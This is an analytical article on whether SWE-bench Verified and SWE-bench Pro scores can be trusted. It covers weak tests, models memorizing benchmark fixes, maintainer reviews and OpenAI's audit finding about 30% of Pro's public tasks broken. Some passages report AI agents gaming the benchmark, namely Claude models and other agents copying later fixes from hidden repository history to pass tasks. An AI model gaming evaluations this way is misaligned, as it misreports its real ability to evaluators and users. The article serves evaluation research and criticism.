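| Correct, and more thorough than the human fix | 15 | 6.0% |

Aleithan and colleagues accepted only the last two groups, a total of 91 patches, which lowers SWE-agent's score to 3.97%. Their paper also gives a corrected score of 5.49%, which seems to include 35 other successes that the team did not review because the logs did not confirm that every test had passed. Adding these to the 91 gives 126 of the 2,294 tasks.

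Both corrected scores exaggerate the effect of weak tests because they exclude patches that may be correct. A patch can be correct even if the issue suggested the fix or the patch changed a different file. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which some correct patches changed different places from the human fix. Removing only the 69 wrong or incomplete patches would lower SWE-agent's score to about 9.5%.

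Some of the verdicts may be wrong. Aleithan and colleagues' example of a wrong fix responds to a request to let Django's `OrderedSet`, a collection that keeps its items in order, be iterated in reverse. They write that the human fix reverses the whole underlying dictionary, while the model's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python means going through its keys in reverse order, so if their description is accurate, the two patches do the same thing.

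On Verified, the team judged 25 of SWE-agent's 112 successes wrong or incomplete. Without them, its score would fall from 22.4% to 17.4%. The human review that produced Verified had concentrated on tests that reject correct patches, so the remaining weak tests are not surprising.

### Passing patches tested again

Later studies ran new tests on patches that had already passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks, then ran them on the human fix and on patches from the leaderboard. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

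The original tests accepted wrong patches for 26 of the 500 Verified tasks. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong. One issue asked for `PolyFit`, a curve-fitting tool in the plotting library seaborn, to handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both the x and y data. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. Its patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had a missing value.

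Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found that the marking program, which reads test results from a text log, sometimes mistook a description for the name of a test. In one Django task, it recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Correcting such errors turned another 79 passes on Verified into failures.

Together, the two corrections removed 169 passes but lowered the best score only from 55.0% to 53.6%. The method could test only tasks that at least one system had solved, and it relied on GPT-4o to generate tests that would expose wrong patches.

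In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran all of each project's existing tests, including those that SWE-bench leaves out, on 877 passing patches from three systems. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test, and the systems' scores fell by 4.5 points on average. The researchers had excluded unreliable tests and tests of coding style, so these failures are strong evidence of real errors.

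The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write tests that would give different results for the human fix and the AI patch. It succeeded for 260 patches, or 29.6%. A different result does not prove that a patch is wrong, so they examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy, which rejected ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The human fix corrected the check, while the AI patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off and therefore also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

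An undecided case came from matplotlib, where saving a figure to a file crashed because Python could not save the figure's canvas object. The human and AI fixes both stopped the crash. After the figure was loaded, the human version still gave access to the canvas, while the AI version left it empty. The issue did not specify which behaviour the user wanted.

Wang and colleagues estimated from the 22 wrong patches that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these had raised scores by an average of 6.4 points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same method would put the increase at about 18 points, so the estimate depends heavily on how one treats behaviour that the issue doesn't specify.

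### Tougher tests and their own mistakes

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for weak tests more aggressively. They told GPT-5 to write tests for code affected by the human fix, including unusual cases. GPT-5 also introduced subtle errors into the human fix that the existing tests didn't catch, then wrote new tests to catch them.

The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and judged that 47 had faulty logic, 35 were incomplete fixes, and 18 had various smaller errors.

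The new tests were meant to catch wrong patches, but on 53 of the 500 tasks they at first unfairly required details specific to the human fix. The researchers found these cases by checking every task and corrected them before reporting the main results. OpenAI had found the same problem in the original tests. Brand and Denain had also warned about this risk, because a test that only the human fix can pass makes a task impossible.

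Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django issue requested that a database tool pass the user's password through an environment variable, a setting that one program hands to another. The human fix converted the password to text first, but 25 AI patches did not, and they fail the new test because its password is not text. The bug is real, but it affects only users who entered their password as something other than text, such as a number, and the test may require more than the issue did.

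The results of these checks on Verified vary widely:

| Check | Passing patches | Rejected or judged wrong | Average loss in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's extra tests, rerun by the SWE-ABS team | 11,041 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| All of the project's own tests (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 4.5 points |
| Estimate from manual review (Wang and colleagues) | 877 | about 97 (11%) | 6.4 points |
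| SWE-ABS tests, without the 53 problem tasks | 11,041 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |
| SWE-ABS tests, after correction | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |
| SWE-agent patches read by hand (Aleithan and colleagues) | 112 | 25 (22.3%) | 5.0 points |

The systems differ from row to row, but UTBoost and SWE-ABS checked the same 11,041 patches and their counts differ by a factor of about 20. A count can be too low because the new tests missed errors, or too high because it includes acceptable patches that differ from the human fix. The 7.8% from the projects' own tests is the most reliable figure, though it is probably too low because those tests don't cover everything either. The true figure for the systems of 2024 and 2025 seems likely to be between 8% and 20%.

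### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) checked patches by asking maintainers whether they would accept them, rather than by writing more tests. ("PR" means pull request.) Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing who had written each one. The AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes and gave a reason.

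The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. After this adjustment, maintainers would not merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were 24.2 points lower on average when maintainers judged the patches than when tests did. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

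These figures are much larger than most estimates of wrong patches because maintainers consider more than correctness when deciding whether to merge. They also rejected patches for long-winded code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Such patches can fix the issue completely, and SWE-bench was not meant to measure style. Only rejections for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code are evidence that the tests accepted a wrong patch. The maintainers reported both of these problems, so grading errors account for part of the gap.

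The case for judging patches by merge decisions is that a project cannot use a patch until someone makes it fit the code. This is a good reason not to read a score of 60% as the share of real issues an agent could close without help. METR makes the same argument, but it does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after a review. METR expects that better prompts would solve many of the style problems.

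The comparison has other weaknesses. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognized some of the human fixes, which would raise the human acceptance rate. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI patches.

It is also unclear whether the gap grew as models improved. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had held the record, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend.

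METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether the rejected patches were good enough to merge. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. With only 27 issues in the sample, the true share of issues with a valid rejected patch could be as high as about 19%.

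### How the balance changes as scores rise

When tests reject correct patches, they lower a system's score only on tasks it is counted as failing. A system that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, which could include all 82 that OpenAI faulted. If the system had actually solved all 82, correcting the results would add 16.4 points to its score. A system that scores 95.5% could gain at most 4.5 points.

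There is no such limit on how many passing patches could be wrong. If 11% of Claude Mythos 5's were, as Wang and colleagues estimated for earlier systems, 10.5 of its 95.5 points would come from wrong patches. Even if all its failures were correct patches that the tests rejected, it would have fixed only 89.5% of the issues. At the 19.8% rate from SWE-ABS, that maximum would be about 81%.

All these studies used patches from systems that scored below 80%, and newer models may make fewer mistakes that tests miss. The SWE-ABS results show little sign of this up to the end of 2025. The top five systems lost between 15% and 21% of their passes, about the same as the average for all 30. In 2024, unfair tests on the original SWE-bench made models look much worse than they were, but at scores above 95% on Verified, errors in the tests are more likely to make models look better than they are.

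## Evidence that models remembered the fixes

OpenAI argues that models saw some SWE-bench Verified tasks in training, that memorizing them raised the models' scores, and that the increase was large enough to distort the results. The evidence that models saw some tasks is strong. Memory clearly helped a model pass at least one task, and it probably helped on others. Nobody has a good measurement of how many points memory added.

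### How a fix gets into training data

Every Verified task comes from a public repository, and developers train their models on large amounts of public code. The issue, the discussion, the human fix and the release notes listing each version's changes are all on open web pages. The benchmark's own files are public too. OpenAI advises benchmark authors to protect such files with passwords, and developers to filter out of their training data any that contain a canary string, a marker added for this purpose. Neither measure removes the original repositories from the training data.

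A model can also learn a fix without seeing the issue or the pull request. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually train models on recent copies of repositories, so that the models learn current code. A recent copy of Django contains repairs from many years ago. The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, included over 85% of the source repositories for six bug-fixing benchmarks. More than half of the human fixes were still present in the repositories' code. A model trained on these copies reads the repaired function as ordinary code, with nothing to link it to a bug report.

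In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a related problem that does not involve memory. Some agents could read the later fix in the repository's history, which evaluators now remove.

In 2023 it was reasonable to argue that memory mattered little. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) quotes the original SWE-bench paper's claim that "difficulty does not correlate with issue resolution date". Models that relied on memory should have done better on older issues, whose fixes were more likely to be in their training data. But Claude 2 resolved only 45 tasks, too few to reveal a modest effect. The same check doesn't work for models from 2025 and 2026, because all the tasks predate their training cutoffs.

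### When memory changes the result

Remembering a fix raises a score only if the model would otherwise have failed the task. If a model remembers a share $m$ of the tasks and could have solved a share $q$ of those anyway, memory adds at most

$$m(1-q)$$

to its score. A model that remembers 20% of the benchmark but could have solved 80% of those tasks gains no more than four points. The gain is much larger when a test requires a detail that the issue leaves out, such as the name of a new function. On such tasks $q$ is close to zero, and almost every fix that the model remembers adds to its score.

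OpenAI first suspected that models remembered the fixes when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of them, Django task 14725, concerns forms for editing several database records at once. The tests require a new option called `edit_only`, but the issue does not explicitly ask for it. In its working notes, GPT-5.2 wrote, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2." It identified its copy of Django as a development version of 4.1, inferred that the option might not exist there yet, and added it.

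This is the clearest published case of memory helping a model to pass. Django's release notes describe the option, so GPT-5.2 may have learned about it without being trained on the benchmark's copy of this task. Knowledge of a library's later versions is useful in ordinary programming, but it can't help with an issue that nobody has fixed yet.

The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on Verified, so remembering their fixes could have added at most that much to GPT-5.2's score. The true figure is probably lower, since good guesses and overly strict reviews could also explain some of the passes. OpenAI published the model's notes for only one of the tasks.

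### Questioning the models

OpenAI then tested whether other companies' models remembered the tasks too. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each Verified task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get each model to reveal what it remembered, and it could rewrite the instructions, change the question or supply the opening words of the answer.

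After each turn, a judge model labelled how much new information about the task appeared and rated the leakage from "none" to "strong". For the strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strong examples the company published.

In one of these, GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of Django task 11099 and asked for the issue and the patch word for word. The bug was that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, because its username pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The human fix replaced `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the end. Gemini reproduced both new lines and the correct line numbers, though it got the issue's title slightly wrong. It could not have worked this out from the task ID. But the fix is so simple that a strong model given the issue would probably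 have found it without remembering it.

OpenAI's other two examples are weaker than its descriptions suggest. The reference patch for Django task 11451 adds a check for a missing username or password, and OpenAI says GPT-5.2 reproduced it exactly. The model recalled the right condition but put the check too early in the function, before Django has looked for the username under other names. That version would reject some valid logins. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The human fix deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from any older copy of Astropy without seeing the fix.

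*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tested a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, on these three tasks and six others, each in five separate sessions. On each of the two Django tasks, the model wrote the same patch all five times without any analysis first, and the patches passed the tests even though the model had seen only the issue. On the Astropy task, its five patches differed and each answer began with an analysis, which Song took as a sign of real reasoning. Identical answers can also mean that a fix is short and obvious, and nine tasks are too few to estimate how common memorization is.

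OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence, only that all three models remembered some and that memory was much rarer on SWE-bench Pro. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough number from a similar experiment. Experts divided each issue into pieces and showed them to a model one round at a time, starting with the task's ID and a few general hints. They looked for correct details in the model's answers that the prompt had not yet contained.

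Every model tested revealed such details on more than 65% of the tasks. This seems to include cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it could guess if it knew the project well. On more than 18% of the tasks, or at least 90, the models recalled part of the patch or the tests. That is much better evidence that they had seen the fixes, although some short patches are easy to guess once the hints become specific.

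### Naming the file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested whether models remembered the benchmark by comparing their results on its tasks with their results on similar tasks from elsewhere. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the text of an issue and the name of the repository, but no code or list of files, and asked each model to name one file that needed changes. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file changed in the human fix.

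OpenAI's o3 did best on Verified. The last column leaves out issues that contain a file path or an import statement, since these can give the answer away:

| Source of the issues | Number | o3, all issues | o3, no path in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same 12 repositories | 217 | 59% | 50% |
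| Seven other popular repositories | 245 | 55% | 47% |

The seven outside repositories include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are at least as well known as most of those in SWE-bench. The paper's abstract gives 53% as the best result on these repositories, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude Opus 4.

If o3 had known the 12 projects well but not remembered the tasks, it should have done about as well on the projects' newer issues. The 17-point drop is far too large to be chance, and all ten models show a similar pattern. But memory of the tasks is not the only possible cause. OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks for their clear issues, which make the file easier to guess. Projects also move and rename files, so a model's knowledge of a project may be out of date for newer issues. The seven-point gap between Verified and the other original tasks could be chance, given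 a sample of 200.

In another test, Liang and colleagues removed the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also occurred in the human version. For Claude Opus 4, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the outside repositories. This result is harder to explain by clearly written issues alone, because an issue rarely determines the exact wording of the code.

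The researchers also showed models only the lines just before each change and asked them to continue. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified tasks. The rate for Anthropic's models rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. It is unclear whether this rise reflects more memorization, because a better model will also correctly predict more short pieces of code it hasn't seen, and the researchers did not run this test on issues from outside the benchmark.

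### Attempts to count the points

None of these tests measures the effect on a score, since a model can remember where a bug was and still have been able to find it. Chen and colleagues came closer by disguising the repositories. They renamed modules, classes and functions throughout, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reordered the code within files, rewrote the part near the bug and reworded the issue. The programs still behaved the same way, and a translator converted the agent's commands back to the original names. The models worked in mini-SWE-agent:

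| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The researchers ran Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its larger drop does not apply to the whole benchmark. Renaming lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, the most of any change the researchers tested separately. Rewording the issue lowered them by at most two points.

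Agents spent more than 80% of their extra steps in the disguised repositories finding and reading code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but ended with the same patch. Much of the knowledge the disguise removed was therefore general knowledge of where things are in Django, which helps anyone who uses Django. The drops of 6 to 14 points measure familiarity with the projects as well as memory of the fixes.

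Misleading names could also make the work harder for a model that remembered nothing. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its score stayed at 17.27%, or 19 solved tasks. This suggests that the disguise alone doesn't make tasks harder, but the sample is too small to be sure. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

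The models in this experiment also scored well below the record scores. GPT-5.1 scored 44.6%, compared with 68% in Epoch AI's test. A stronger setup might have navigated the unfamiliar code successfully more often.

Wu and colleagues instead removed contaminated tasks from the results. They first tested whether a model had trained on a repository by asking it to complete snippets that appear repeatedly there but rarely elsewhere. Then they checked whether the human fix was still in the code when the model's training data ended. If both were true, they counted the task as contaminated and recalculated the leaderboard scores without it.

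The top ten systems lost more than 20% of their original resolved rate on tasks expected to take a developer one to four hours. The effect of contamination shrank from 40% for 2023 models to 5% for 2025 models, which is just under four percentage points on a score of 75%.

The researchers attribute the smaller effect to newer models' better general skill. But the 2023 figure depends on few successes, as the best system of that year probably resolved only 22 of the Verified tasks. The group of one-to-four-hour tasks is also small, with 42 tasks. The method counts a fix as contaminated if the model probably saw it, whether or not the model remembered it. The tasks left after the removal are those whose fixes the project later rewrote, and these tasks may be harder for other reasons.

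### Anthropic's memorization screen

Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on Verified, 13.1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6. In the model's system card, Anthropic acknowledges signs of memorization but argues that it does not explain the improvement.

Anthropic screened the patches after the tests. A Claude model compared each patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the model being tested had memorized the fix. It looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, or the same unusual comment, and was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program flagged patches that copied many of the human fix's comments. If either method flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic removed the task for all of them.

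In one flagged case, Mythos Preview wrote and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human-written solution at the end and reproduced its exact helper functions. Memory clearly affected the patch, but the model might have passed without that memory.

Anthropic repeated the comparison at many cut-off probabilities. At its reference setting of 0.7, the screen removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks, which would be 40 to 75 tasks on Verified. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points, so at least 9.6 points of its 13.1-point lead on Verified remained.

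Anthropic shows the scores without the flagged tasks only as curves on a chart. It describes Mythos Preview's score as roughly stable, which means that it stayed near 93.9%, while the older models did better once the flagged tasks were gone. The overall lead is a weighted average of the leads on flagged and unflagged tasks. If the lead on Verified narrowed by the full 3.5 points and $f$ is the share of tasks removed, the lead $x$ on the flagged tasks satisfies

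$$13.1=(1-f)\times 9.6+f\,x$$

This gives a lead of 33 points if the screen removed 15% of the tasks and 53 points if it removed 8%. Anthropic accepts that the pattern fits a model that had memorized some hard tasks its predecessors could not solve. Even in this worst case, most of the jump came from tasks without visible signs of memorization. Anthropic also reports similar gains on private tests that are not in any training data, though outsiders cannot check them.

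The screen is good evidence against memory as the main cause of the jump, but it can miss memory that leaves few traces in a patch. A model that remembers only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the code itself and pass, and its patch may look no more suspicious than any other. The screen is also little help in estimating how much memory raised both models' scores. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had remembered the same fixes, both scores would be too high, but the gap between them would not change.

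Anthropic disclosed less in later releases. In a footnote to its April announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, it wrote that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 "holds" without the flagged tasks. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a personal blog post, objects that the company did not identify the tasks or give the score without them. For Claude Mythos 5's 95.5%, Anthropic only refers readers back to the screening of Mythos Preview. At least 11.8 points of that score must come from tasks that OpenAI considered faulty, which are the tasks where memory would help most. Anthropic has not reported how many of the passing patches its screen would flag.

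## The same rise on SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, built SWE-bench Pro partly to avoid the faulty tests and memorized fixes that cast doubt on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score rose even faster on Pro, from 23.3% in September 2025 to 80.3% in June 2026. A month later, OpenAI concluded that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken.

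### Larger changes and fuller instructions

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. The 731 public tasks come from 11 repositories and are the basis of nearly all published scores. Scale keeps the rest private. Of these, 858 come from 12 other open-source repositories and 276 from code that belongs to 18 startups.

The tasks require much larger changes than those in Verified, where 161 of the 500 tasks need an edit of only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues left out such small edits, and the average reference patch changes 107 lines in four files. The tasks include new features as well as bug fixes, in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No repository supplies more than 100 tasks, so no single project affects the score as much as Django does in Verified.

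All the public repositories use the GPL or a similar "copyleft" licence. Anyone who distributes software containing such code must generally release that software on the same terms, and Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. Companies could still do so, because the code is on the open web.

Reviewers for Verified removed tasks whose tests check details that the issue doesn't state. For Pro, people instead rewrote the issue and added a list of requirements, along with the names of any functions or classes that the tests call.

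One task is to add a feature to Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, that fetches missing book data from Google Books. Under the requirements, one function must be called `stage_from_google_books`, and the program must log a warning and skip a book if Google returns more than one match. The feature request already includes returning no result when there are several matches, but it doesn't mention the function's name or the warning, so a programmer who saw only the request would have to guess both.

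Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Pro therefore tests how well a model carries out a detailed specification much more than how well it works out what a user wants.

### From 23% to 80%

On Scale AI's first leaderboard for SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7%, though both had scored about 75% on Verified. Scale presented the drop as a sign of how much harder the new tasks were.

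Much of the drop came from the limits on each run, which were 50 turns and $2. Under these limits, 73% of GPT-5's failed runs at high reasoning effort ended without a submitted patch. Scale later removed the cost limit and allowed 250 turns. In the same scaffold, GPT-5 at high effort then scored 41.8%, up from 25.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, up from 17.6%.

The later scores mostly come from the developers. R&D World (2026) collected those for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Mythos-class models, mainly from system cards. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, copies a system card's figures for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the website gmagazine gives the score for Claude Opus 5. The 2025 scores are from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, except the second one for Claude Opus 4.5. That one and the score for Claude Opus 4.6 are Anthropic's figures, as listed in CAIS's *Evaluating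 AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.)

| Date | Model | Pro, public tasks | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-5, with limits | 23.3% | 74.9% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | 77.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% (Scale), 51.6% (Anthropic) | 80.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 80.8% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 80.6% |
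| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 77.8% | 93.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 87.6% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | not reported |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 88.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% | 95.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 96.0% |

Scores on the two benchmarks moved together. When scores on Verified stalled near 81%, Anthropic's and Google's flagship models also stayed within three points of each other on Pro, where they had plenty of room to improve. Faulty tests on Verified are therefore unlikely to fully explain the plateau there. The April jump also appears on both benchmarks. Mythos Preview failed about half as many Pro tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and about a third as many Verified tasks.

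The highest independently confirmed score is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on Scale's leaderboard, well below the highest reported scores. The leaderboard includes none of the models with reported scores above 61.5%.

The smaller gaps between scores are hard to interpret because the scaffolds differ. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% when CAIS tested it with only a command line and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI reported 57.7%, and Scale measured 59.1% in mini-SWE-agent. For GPT-5, CAIS found a 25-point gap between the command line and Codex.

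The tests also changed slightly. According to the benchmark's code page, in February 2026 Scale removed some that it had included by mistake or that were out of date, such as tests that required the year to be 2025.

### How fast Pro rose compared with Verified

Scores on Pro went from 23% to 80% in less than nine months. On Verified, a similar rise took nearly 20 months, from SWE-agent's 22.4% in April 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% in November 2025.

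Most of this difference comes from Pro's artificially low starting point. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025 and could solve 42.7% of the tasks once Scale relaxed the limits. From that model to Claude Mythos 5, the failure rate fell from 57.3% to 19.7% in about 12.5 months, which gives a halving time of

$$\frac{12.5\times\ln 2}{\ln(57.3/19.7)}\approx 8.1\text{ months}$$

The failure rate on Verified halved about every nine months until November 2025. The remaining difference between Pro and Verified may come from the scaffolds, because Scale tested Sonnet 4 and Anthropic tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.7 points higher than Scale's. If Sonnet 4 had gained as much from Anthropic's setup, the halving time on Pro would also be about nine months.

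By the time Scale published SWE-bench Pro, developers had been training models for more than a year in the skills it tested, such as searching repositories, editing files and running tests.

### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026, when it abandoned Verified. It withdrew the recommendation in a post on 8 July. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the post appeared the day before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

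The audit started with an automated filter that analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for each of the 731 public tasks. It flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents and a researcher labelled 200 of them as broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, software engineers labelled 249 as broken (34.1%). Five engineers looked at each task and formed their own opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

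OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. Two of them, overly strict tests and unstated requirements, correspond to the narrow and wide tests it had found in Verified. The other two are tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass, and misleading instructions, which contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour.

The added requirements can themselves introduce a fault, as in a second Open Library task, which involves a function that writes out a book's table of contents. The examples in the instructions put one space before the first vertical bar on each line, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that copies the examples exactly will fail.

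The true share of broken tasks could be higher or lower than OpenAI's 30%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, and some of them may be faulty. But reviewers who know a filter has flagged a task may be quicker to find fault with it. OpenAI also had something to gain from finding faults, since Anthropic led on Pro by more than 20 points when the audit appeared. The spacing error is easy to check, but OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot check the total.

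### Broken tasks that are easy to pass

For Verified, a rough ceiling followed from the assumption that no model could pass a faulty task. The same calculation for Pro gives

$$\frac{731-200}{731}=72.6\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{731-249}{731}=65.9\%$$

depending on which review one uses. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that one review called broken, or 105 of the 249 from the other.

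But this calculation treats every broken task as impossible, even though tests that check too little make a task easier. The agents and the researcher counted about 30 such tasks, and the engineers counted about 69. Without those tasks, the two reviews nearly agree, at about 170 and 180 broken tasks, and the ceilings rise to 76.7% and 75.4%. Mythos 5 then needs to have passed only 26 to 36 tasks that looked unfair.

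A model may have earned some of those passes by ignoring a misleading example and following the existing code, by guessing an unstated requirement, or by remembering the original change. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April included a note next to its Pro score that laboratories had found evidence of memorization, so the licences did not keep the code out of training data entirely.

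Scores can also be too high because some tests check too little. If every pass on those tasks were an incomplete fix, Mythos 5's score would be four to nine points too high. Overly strict tests lower scores, and OpenAI's counts alone aren't enough to tell which effect is larger. A single figure such as "30% broken" therefore can't be used to set a maximum score or to correct a reported one.

### Answers left in the repository

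Models could also pass without solving the task, because Pro's software environments included each project's full history. The scaffold reset the files to their state before the fix but left later changes in a hidden folder, where a model with shell access could find them. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve, which makes coding benchmarks, had found Claude models doing this and counted such passes as cheating.

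CAIS had collected examples too. Its version of Pro hides the history until grading, gives the agent a repository with a single entry, and blocks GitHub's websites. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in CAIS's tests and 51.6% in Anthropic's, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in CAIS's and 53.4% in Anthropic's. If CAIS used its protected version for both models, as it did when it checked GPT-5.4, they did not need the stored answers to reach their published scores. There is no such comparison for the models that scored above 60%.

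Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, used a hard subset of Pro in its index of coding agents. It dropped the subset in mid-June because some models had copied fixes from the history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It replaced the subset with Datacurve's DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks.

After the change, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on the Pro subset, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. Copying by rival models could explain part of the new order, but so could the change in tasks, since a model can be better at one set than another.

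### A proposal for audit trails

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a rule for coding benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with:

- the results of any human review, including which tasks the reviewers removed
- the details that the tests require but the task description omits
- the steps taken to prevent and detect leaked solutions
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one
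- an account of the remaining uncertainty

Pro is a good example of why this would help. If OpenAI had published its 200 labels, anyone with a model's results could have scored the model on the other 531 tasks and seen how much of the climb to 80% came from sound tasks. Without the labels, readers can only trust the old scores or ignore them.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose what the test contained or how it was checked.

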